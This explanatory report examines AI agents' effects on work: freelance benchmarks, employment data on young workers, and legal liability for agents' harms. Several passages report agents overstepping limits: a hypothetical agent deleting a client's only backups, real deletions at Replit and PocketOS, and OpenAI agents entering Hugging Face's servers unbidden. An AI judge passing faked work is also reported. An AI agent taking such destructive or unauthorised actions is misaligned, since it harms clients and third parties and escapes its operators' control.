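Many early studies of AI at work covered assistants, which help a person who still does the job. In customer support, an AI assistant raises average productivity and helps less experienced workers most, according to SKEMA Publika's *Artificial intelligence and employment*. If an assistant made every clerk 15% faster, 87 clerks could handle the cases that used to take 100, and demand would have to rise 15% to keep everyone employed. If the employer delegated whole cases to an agent, demand would have to rise more than four times as much.

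Delegation also changes who benefits. An assistant gives new clerks some of the knowledge that experienced clerks have, but an agent takes over the simple cases that new clerks learn from. Directing an agent also requires some knowledge. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for people with intermediate or higher expertise. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

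Knowledge of the problem mattered, but a coding background made little difference. People in software occupations succeeded in about 30% of sessions, and people in other occupations in about 26%. An accountant who knows the rules for closing the books may therefore get more from a coding agent than a programmer who doesn't. An AI model judged each user's expertise from the session itself, which weakens the comparison between novices and experts because a session that went well may have made the user look more expert.

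### The Remote Labor Index

The most direct test of whether agents can take over whole pieces of paid work is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. It uses 240 projects that people had already completed, most of them for clients on the freelance platform Upwork. The projects range from architecture and product design to games and data analysis. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less.

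The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three human evaluators compare its files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, successfully completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. These were mostly cheap projects, worth $1,720 in total out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Many failures were basic. Across the agents tested, evaluators rated 46% of the deliverables as poor quality, 36% as incomplete and 18% as corrupted, with some in more than one category. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

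The score reached 4% by February 2026 and 15.8% with Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the Fable 5 result as 16.1% and dated it to July. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 of 240 projects. The same table lists 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. More than half of the rise since October 2025 therefore came with the release of Fable 5.2.

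Better test conditions explain some of the earlier growth. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software, so better models probably account for most of the later rise.

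A client who uses an agent pays for its failures as well as its successes, so success on 41.3% of projects would not let the client replace 41.3% of freelancers. The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If every attempt used the whole budget, each acceptable project would cost $949 at a success rate of 15.8%, which is more than the average freelancer charged, and $363 at a rate of 41.3%. The client also has to pay somebody to check which projects are acceptable.

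How long a project takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, and this holds fairly well in programming. On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate does not fall as projects take freelancers longer. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

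The index leaves out much ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with the client, working in a team or doing anything physical, as well as work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as the programming behind a website. The index is therefore weighted towards images, video and sound, and provides little evidence about support-desk work.

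Brand and Burnham add that each brief contains everything the agent needs, whereas an employee usually has to find out what the client wants, work around company policy and revise the job after comments. They expect agents that score highly to change people's jobs more than eliminate them, with workers spending more time on planning, delegating and checking. That seems right for most office work, but it would not protect a freelancer who only produces logos from complete briefs.

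Other agent tests have similar gaps. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 benchmarks to American occupations. The tests concentrated on computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, yet these fields supplied only 1.4% and 0.3% of the test examples. Agents may be better or worse at such work than their scores suggest, because few people have measured it.

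Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested agents on its staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context as an employee would. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models earned 65% of the available marks on average in October. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of these two newer models, nor any of four others, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model that completes two thirds of a task can save its user much of the work, but the employer still needs someone who can do the rest.

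### What the employment records show

Most studies of whether employers have acted on these abilities use the same method. Researchers score each occupation's exposure to AI and then compare the scores with employment records, as Brookings explains. The most detailed American study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). Banque de France's *Generative AI* does something similar with French hiring, and Statistics Canada has looked at young Canadians, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Goldman Sachs has instead added up the layoffs that companies blame on AI, as Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

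| Source | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, August 2026 | US payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, by age and occupation | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones |
| Banque de France, October 2026 | Permanent hires and contract terminations by occupation, and total employment by firms' use of AI | Permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but total employment at heavy AI users was not clearly different |
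| Statistics Canada, November 2026 | Hiring of young people in jobs with more and less exposure to AI | No broad evidence that AI substantially cut hiring, since youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |
| Goldman Sachs, December 2026 | Count of layoffs that companies attributed to AI, from May 2023 through October 2026 | 208,000 layoffs |

The American figure of 19% is a gap between two groups of young workers. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three:

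1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment across all ages grew by about 6% in the sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread displacement. But the gap for young workers has been widening. It was 15% by the same measure in July 2025.

A chart published by Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, shows that employment of young customer service representatives fell after ChatGPT's release, while employment of older ones held steady or grew.

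Nearly all of the gap comes from hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely to leave or lose their jobs than before, but firms hired fewer of them. Base pay hardly changed, which may mean wages are slow to adjust. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, a large part of pay in the most exposed occupations, so they could miss some of the effect on earnings.

The French results are similar. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hires in office occupations. Contract terminations also fell. Fewer hires and fewer departures can leave the total number of employees unchanged, which would explain why the Banque de France sees no clear drop in employment at firms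 that use AI heavily.

The Canadian result is a reason for caution in blaming AI. If hiring of young people falls in warehouses and restaurants as well as in offices, something else, such as a weak economy, is probably responsible for much of the fall. In the American data, by contrast, employment of young workers grew in jobs less exposed to AI. Both findings can be right, since the countries' economies differ and one study measures hiring while the other measures the number of people employed.

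### How much of the gap is due to AI

Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation of the American data flawed. Partly at their suggestion, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates could explain the data instead. American rates began rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage hiring. When they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth, compared with the least exposed, stayed at 18 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs. But the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and then fell, which is hard to explain if interest rates were the main cause.

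Education is a stronger objection. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the decline, from 18 points to 9. If something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But generative AI is particularly good at knowledge that people learn from books and courses. An occupation's share of graduates may therefore partly measure its exposure to AI, in which case the adjustment removes some of AI's effect. The data are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

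Before ChatGPT, during the pandemic, the exposed occupations had also gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones. They have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline reversed the pandemic gain, so the remaining 17 or so need another explanation.

The size of the national effect is the least certain part. The payroll records come from ADP, which serves relatively large firms, and the main analysis includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout. In a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, and it could have been zero. The payroll data give 13.2 points for a comparable period. Government records broken down by age and industry, however, show a pattern consistent with the payroll data. Young people's prospects in exposed occupations have therefore probably worsened, but 19% may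 be too high for the country as a whole.

### Whether agents are responsible

None of these studies separates the effect of agents from that of other AI. The main exposure score in the American study dates from the GPT-4 period and measures how well a language model could help with each occupation's tasks, whether or not the model can act through tools. The timing also suggests a cause broader than agents. AI World describes a 2025 study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum of 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, which identified firms adopting AI by their job advertisements for staff to integrate it. Junior hiring at the adopting firms slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment kept growing. Large software companies did not begin selling agents in earnest until 2024, so agents cannot have caused the start of the slowdown.

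Agents may have contributed to the later stages of the fall in young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do, divided into requests that hand over a task and requests for help with one. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation by which their occupation leaned more towards handing over tasks. Requests for help were not associated with such a fall, and among workers over 40 they were associated with slightly faster employment growth. This is the closest available evidence on delegation, but it also counts asking a chatbot to write a whole letter as handing over a task, and it covers only one company's products.

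Comparing firms that deploy agents with similar firms that don't would be more informative, but still not conclusive, because the firms that buy agents may already be growing faster or be shorter of money. Firms may also stop hiring because they expect agents to improve, before any agent has taken over a task. In a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and that firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

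There is less evidence on new demand. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, finds that clients are changing which freelance services they ask for, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. This is consistent with automation creating tasks as well as removing them, but it does not show that the freelancers who lost work got the new projects.

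### Layoffs, hiring and employers' reasons

A firm can eliminate many jobs without laying anyone off. Suppose 30% of the clerks on the 100-person support desk leave each year, and the shop stops replacing them when it buys the agent. After about 17 months, the desk is down to the 60 people it needs. The 40 lost jobs don't appear in layoff counts. The people who lose out are those the shop would otherwise have hired, and most of them never learn that the jobs existed.

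Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, told Bloomberg in December 2024 that the company had stopped hiring about a year earlier and shrunk from 4,500 employees to 3,500 as people left at the normal rate. He also said AI could already do all the jobs that people do. That claim was premature, but the hiring freeze was real, and a count of layoffs would not have included the resulting drop in staff.

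The 208,000 layoffs that Goldman Sachs counted over 42 months come to about 5,000 a month. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics normally counts well over a million layoffs and discharges a month, so even if all of Goldman's were in the United States, they would make up less than half of one percent of the total. Goldman's count also does not subtract jobs that AI creates. Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend. A laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to take one of those jobs, but an estimate of AI's effect on total employment has to include them.

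The count also depends on what employers choose to say. A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may blame AI for its cuts to look efficient to investors. Another may cut staff to pay for computing equipment, which makes AI the reason for the layoffs even though no AI took over the work. Both practices inflate the count. But an employer that does replace workers with AI may call it a "restructuring" to avoid bad publicity or a union dispute, and no employer has to explain why it never advertised a job. These omissions lower the count, and nobody knows which error is larger.

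Payroll records avoid this problem because they do not rely on anyone's explanation, but researchers have to infer the cause. The layoff count is more useful for spotting where employers think AI is replacing people. Goldman sees the clearest pressure in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

### What the deployer stands to lose

A firm that replaces staff with agents also risks discovering too late that it still needed the staff. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting that it had not properly assessed whether it needed the jobs.

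Klarna partly reversed its policy as well. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. The company kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Both companies were using earlier technology than today's agents. Two well-known cases also cannot show how often automation fails, because firms that rehire have little reason to announce it.

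The support desk shows how easily such a mistake can happen. Suppose that the agent closes 60% of cases, but one in five of those customers comes back because the problem was not solved. That returns 12% of all cases to the clerks. If each one now takes as long as a difficult case, because the clerk has to undo the agent's work and placate the customer, the desk needs

100 × (0.4 + 0.12) × 1.5 = 78 people

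A shop that had already cut the desk to 60 people would be 18 short. The agent's reported resolution rate would still be 60%, unless the shop counted the customers who came back.

The loss of expertise takes longer to show. Clerks learn to handle difficult cases by starting with easy ones, which the agent now takes. If the desk needs 60 experienced people, loses 10% of them each year and trains nobody, it will have about 35 after five years. The shop can hire from competitors, but this stops working if they have all cut their junior posts too. Each firm saves money by leaving the training to others, so the shortage could become worse than any of them intended.

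How serious this becomes depends on how much expertise people need to direct agents. Anthropic's data are somewhat reassuring, because most of the gain in success came between novice and intermediate users, and experts did only a little better. A firm may therefore manage with fewer specialists. But it still needs to turn novices into competent users, which firms usually do by hiring juniors, and that hiring has fallen.

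Staff cuts also weaken supervision. If checking each of the agent's cases took a clerk a tenth of the time it once took to handle, the 100-person desk in the original example would need four people for checking, in addition to the 60 who handle the difficult cases. An employer that keeps only 60 has nobody free to check. The clerks can do the checks between other cases, but then each approval gets less time, with the effects on attention already described. The experienced clerks, who are best at catching subtle errors, also have the longest queue of difficult cases.

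Replacing human checkers with software can let an agent's poor work through. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. On the newer GPT-5.5, the judge accepted 17.9% of the projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every project that was good enough, about 65% of the ones it accepted were not. In one project, the client asked for a rendering of a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and unfinished. Anyone who opened the model in the right program would have noticed, but the judge, like many agents, was poor at operating such programs.

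A smaller staff is also less able to cope if the agent fails. If it goes offline for a day, 60 clerks have to do work that used to occupy 100, and none of them may have handled a routine refund for months. A shop can limit this risk by cutting jobs only as clerks leave, and by pausing the cuts when returned cases or waiting times rise. This saves money more slowly than dismissing 40 clerks at once, but the shop can stop halfway if the agent does less than its seller promised.

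## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does

An agent cannot own money or answer a lawsuit, so when it causes a loss, a person or a company has to pay. Under existing law, the deployer usually pays first. How much it can recover from the agent builder or the model developer depends mostly on its contracts with them, which these suppliers write to limit what they owe.

### A $2 million loss

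Suppose an IT firm moves clients' records from old systems to new ones. It pays an agent builder $60,000 a year for an agent that runs on a large developer's model. During one job, the agent hits an error, treats a storage volume as a leftover copy and deletes it. The volume held an engineering company's design records and their only backups. Recreating the records and replacing the lost business costs the engineering company $2 million.

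The IT firm is the deployer, and the engineering company is its client. The client has no contract with the builder or the developer.

| Claim | What the client must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, against the deployer | The deployer broke a promise, and the loss was of a kind both sides could expect | Any cap in the client's own contract |
| Negligence, against the deployer | The deployer owed a duty of care, was careless, and so caused foreseeable damage | The deployer may have been careful |
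| Negligence, against the builder | The same, but with no contract to support the duty | Courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial loss |
| Negligence, against the model developer | The developer's carelessness caused the loss, despite the choices the builder and deployer made later | The same rule, and the developer holds most of the evidence |
| Product liability, against the builder or developer | A defective product caused damage that the rules cover | The rules often exclude business data |

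The client's best claim is against the deployer, because their contract already sets out what the deployer owed. If the client wins in full, the deployer pays $2 million and then turns to the builder. The builder's contract caps its liability at one year's fees, which leaves the deployer with

$2,000,000 − $60,000 = $1,940,000

before any insurance. Such terms are common. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, note that providers often disclaim consequential damages, which are losses that follow indirectly from a failure, such as lost business. Even the $60,000 is uncertain, since the deployer has to prove that the builder broke the contract. If the builder promised only access to the software, and the software was available, the deployer may recover nothing.

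The deployer can protect itself in the same way. If its contract with the client caps its own liability at K, then

deployer's loss = min($2,000,000, K) − recovery from the builder

If K is $500,000 and there is a full recovery from the builder, the deployer loses $440,000 and the client loses $1.5 million. The client also bears most of the loss if the deployer is a small firm that goes bankrupt.

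### Contract

The deployer's liability for breach of contract depends heavily on the wording of its promise. If the IT firm promised to deliver the records intact, it has broken the contract whether an employee or an agent deleted them. If it promised only reasonable skill and care, the client has to show that the firm was careless, much as in a negligence claim.

Courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, but many contracts lift the cap for deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence. Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts reject some unreasonable caps in a supplier's standard terms, and German courts also review standard terms between businesses. A deployer that could have negotiated a higher cap for a higher fee will find it hard to argue that the lower one was unreasonable.

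Suppliers' terms commonly make the customer responsible for checking the software's output, but customers buy agents to avoid checking every step. A customer could argue that a supplier cannot advertise an agent as able to work unattended and then blame the customer for not supervising it. This argument has some force if the advertising was specific, but it may well fail against a clearly worded contract.

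The cap does not bind the client, who never agreed to it. If the client could prove the builder was negligent, it could in principle recover the full $2 million from the builder. But the cap can limit what the deployer recovers. Suppose a court finds the builder 40% to blame, a share of $800,000. A deployer that had paid the client in full could normally recover that share from the builder, but a broadly worded cap would limit the deployer to $60,000.

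### Negligence

Negligence depends on what a reasonable firm would have done. American judges sometimes treat this as a comparison of costs, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss without it and L is the size of the loss.

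Suppose the IT firm faces a 1% chance each year of a deletion that causes $2 million in losses, an expected loss of $20,000. If an approval gate would prevent nearly all such deletions for $5,000 a year in staff time, going without one looks careless. If the only effective precaution cost $50,000 a year, the firm could reasonably do without it, and the client would then have no negligence claim. Xu and colleagues derive a similar rule, under which human review of an agent's action is worthwhile if it reduces expected claims by at least its extra cost. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows with much confidence how likely an agent is to cause harm.

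A deployer's argument that nobody could have predicted what the agent did may fail, because courts usually require a defendant to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, and the exact sequence of events matters less. After the widely reported deletions at Replit and PocketOS, a firm that gives an agent access to live data can hardly call a deletion unforeseeable. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

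How much care a deployer owes is less clear, because the industry has few settled customs. In *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk*, a guide for businesses, the American law firm Shumaker expects plaintiffs to argue that a company gave an agent broad access without adequate testing, monitoring or transaction controls. The firm recommends extra approval for deletions and warns that a company needs "evidence of actual oversight, not merely evidence of a button". The research on approval fatigue supports this warning. A log with 12,000 approvals an hour could hurt the deployer in court, because it would show that nobody had time to read them.

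Causation is easier to prove against the deployer than against the developer. The client can show that an approval step or a separate backup would have saved the records. To show that a flaw in the model caused the deletion, the client may need the developer's internal test results, and running the same task again may not reproduce the error.

Negligence law could also leave a stranger harmed by an agent uncompensated. If the deployer took reasonable care, it would not be negligent, and the stranger would have no contract to rely on. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Several of the proposed reforms try to close this gap.

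### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's general rule already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Assembly Bill 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section would cover the developer, the builder and the deployer in the $2 million case.

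The section still lets defendants raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The IT firm could therefore argue that it had no reason to expect the deletion, or that the builder was mostly to blame, but it could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted by itself.

The bill's sponsor called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition, in force since January 1, 2026, "narrow but targeted", which fits the text better. The client still has to prove its case. An agent's autonomy can also be used at trial as evidence of what the defendant could foresee, and judges will have to decide when using that evidence amounts to the forbidden defence.

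### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control, such as an estate agent who sells a house for its owner. Software cannot agree to this or owe the duties that come with it. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) notes that AI agents have no inherent legal status and that nobody can sue them.

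An AI agent can commit its deployer to a contract. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. If a Dot, OpenAI's personal agent, orders goods by mistake and a trader ships them, the trader may therefore have a binding contract with the Dot's user, though it has none with OpenAI.

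Shumaker adds that a customer may rely on apparent authority, a doctrine that binds a principal when its own conduct gives an outsider reason to believe that somebody may act for it. A shop that puts an agent on its refund desk gives customers reason to believe that the agent may grant refunds. A private instruction to refund no more than $100 may not protect the shop from a customer who never saw it. But the customer's belief has to be reasonable, and nobody could reasonably believe that a shop meant to refund $50,000 for a kettle.

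Autonomy makes obvious mistakes harder for courts to handle. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a program traded at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. Singapore's highest court asked what the programmer had known when writing the program, because the code fixed in advance what the program would do. It found that the programmer had not known of a mistake and ruled against the exchange. This test works badly for a language-model agent, since no programmer chose its response to a particular price.

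Replacing an employee with an AI agent can also weaken the claim of a victim, especially one who has no contract with the firm. If an employee of the IT firm had carelessly deleted the records at work, the firm would normally be liable for the employee's negligence, however carefully it had chosen and trained the employee. An AI agent is not an employee, so a client who sues in negligence has to show that the firm itself was careless, although a client with a well-drafted contract loses little.

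### Air Canada's chatbot and later cases

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI involved a refund of a few hundred dollars. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking flights to Toronto. The chatbot wrote that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket date. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

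On February 14, 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's small-claims Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to somebody who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called that "a remarkable submission", and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

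The reasoning would apply even more strongly to an agent that pays or refuses a refund itself. But Business Law Today points out that the decision did not come from a court. Air Canada also defended the case poorly. It relied on contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never decided whether those terms would have protected it. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision gives little guidance on how much testing counts as reasonable care.

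A German court took a similar view of Google in June 2026. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Both decisions concern words that a company presented to the public, so neither settles who pays when an agent damages a stranger's property.

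In an American case, the job applicant Derek Mobley claims that screening tools supplied by the software company Workday discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent, because they had delegated to it the task of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the court allowed applicants aged 40 and over across the country to join the age-discrimination claim. These preliminary rulings did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, but they show how a supplier could become directly liable for a task its customer hands over, even though the software has no legal status.

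### Product liability and the new EU rules

Under product liability, a manufacturer has to pay if a defect in its product caused damage that the law covers, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The first difficulty with software is whether it counts as a product, and American courts disagree about this. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim to proceed that the chatbot service Character.AI was a defective product, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. The question was also disputed in Europe, according to heise online's *Software providers beware*.

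The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), includes software in its definition of a product (Article 4). Its introductory recitals extend this to AI systems and to software that customers use over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that develops a product for its own use, which could include a shop that writes its own refund agent. The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless somebody develops or supplies it commercially.

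Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. A warning is not enough to make an unsafe product safe, so a builder could not avoid liability by writing "this agent may delete files" in its terms. But the directive sets no minimum reliability for agents. A court could reasonably find that one unwanted deletion in a million tasks is acceptable and that one in a hundred is not, but it would have no set figure for judging the rates in between.

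Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 help them:

- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
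- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. A developer would have trouble using this defence for an agent that deletes files, since that danger is well known.

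Under Article 13, a company owes the victim the same amount even if a third party also contributed to the damage. A builder whose agent was unreasonably easy to hijack through prompt injection could not reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker. Under Article 15, no contract can limit what the company owes the injured person, so the $60,000 cap would not apply to that claim. The cap might still determine how the companies divide the bill among themselves.

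The directive would cover none of the engineering company's $2 million loss. Under Articles 1 and 5, only individual people can receive compensation, and Article 6 covers lost data only if nobody used it for professional purposes. If the agent had destroyed a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them, though it might have no financial loss if it had a free backup. A photographer who kept family and client pictures in one archive could not claim for any files used partly for work. Purely financial losses, such as a payment to the wrong account, do not trigger liability either.

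The directive therefore covers few of the losses that business agents typically cause. It will matter more for consumer agents, and for agents that control cars, medical devices or household equipment, where a fault can injure people.

### When the EU rules take effect

The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. A correction moved this date one day earlier than in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new rules. A routine bug fix would not qualify, but replacing an agent's underlying model could if it both raises the risk and changes what the agent does in ways the original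 risk assessment did not foresee.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were slow to pass them. By Reed Smith's count, fewer than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while 12 of the 27 member states had draft laws and five had made no visible progress. Later, Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a German parliamentary vote for October 8, and a statement from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the law had passed that week. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself to sue a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

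The national laws should be nearly identical, because the directive lets countries be stricter or more lenient only in certain cases. But Reed Smith found some differences. Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could help claimants use the presumptions.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including claims by businesses. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The directive would not have made the deployer or the builder liable without fault, but it could have helped the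 engineering company prove its case. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* explains that national law still governs liability for AI outside the areas that EU law harmonises.

### Intrusions nobody ordered

Hacking laws are hard to apply when an agent breaks into a computer without being told to. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Even its provision on reckless damage requires intentional access. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the offender to know the access is unauthorised. A criminal who orders an agent to steal data clearly meets these tests, because the agent is only a tool. But nobody at OpenAI told its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, and an agent's own "intention" does not count because the agent is not a legal person.

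Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in a legal dispute over who "accesses" a computer when a person uses an agent. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under the hacking law and won a temporary ban on the agent. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban because Amazon was unlikely to prove that the AI tool had "accessed" its servers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses a site through the agent.

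Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. The ruling is preliminary and concerns one statute, and Amazon could still try to win on other grounds.

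Crocker (2026), in *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF that Building a Web Browser Doesn’t Violate*, welcomes the ruling as a commonsense technical reading of the law. Crocker writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sided with Perplexity on this point. The court's approach is reasonable because a company that makes a browser should not be treated as a hacker whenever a customer misuses it. But the approach also moves legal risk to users, a point Techdirt makes in the headline of *Ninth Circuit* (2026): "Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might."

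The ruling does not resolve an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI had developed the models and was running the agents, so if the user is treated as the one accessing the computer, that would be OpenAI. A prosecutor would still have to show that someone at OpenAI intended the access. A company that repeated the test with the same weak barriers would be easier to accuse of recklessness, but recklessness is not enough under a law that requires intentional access.

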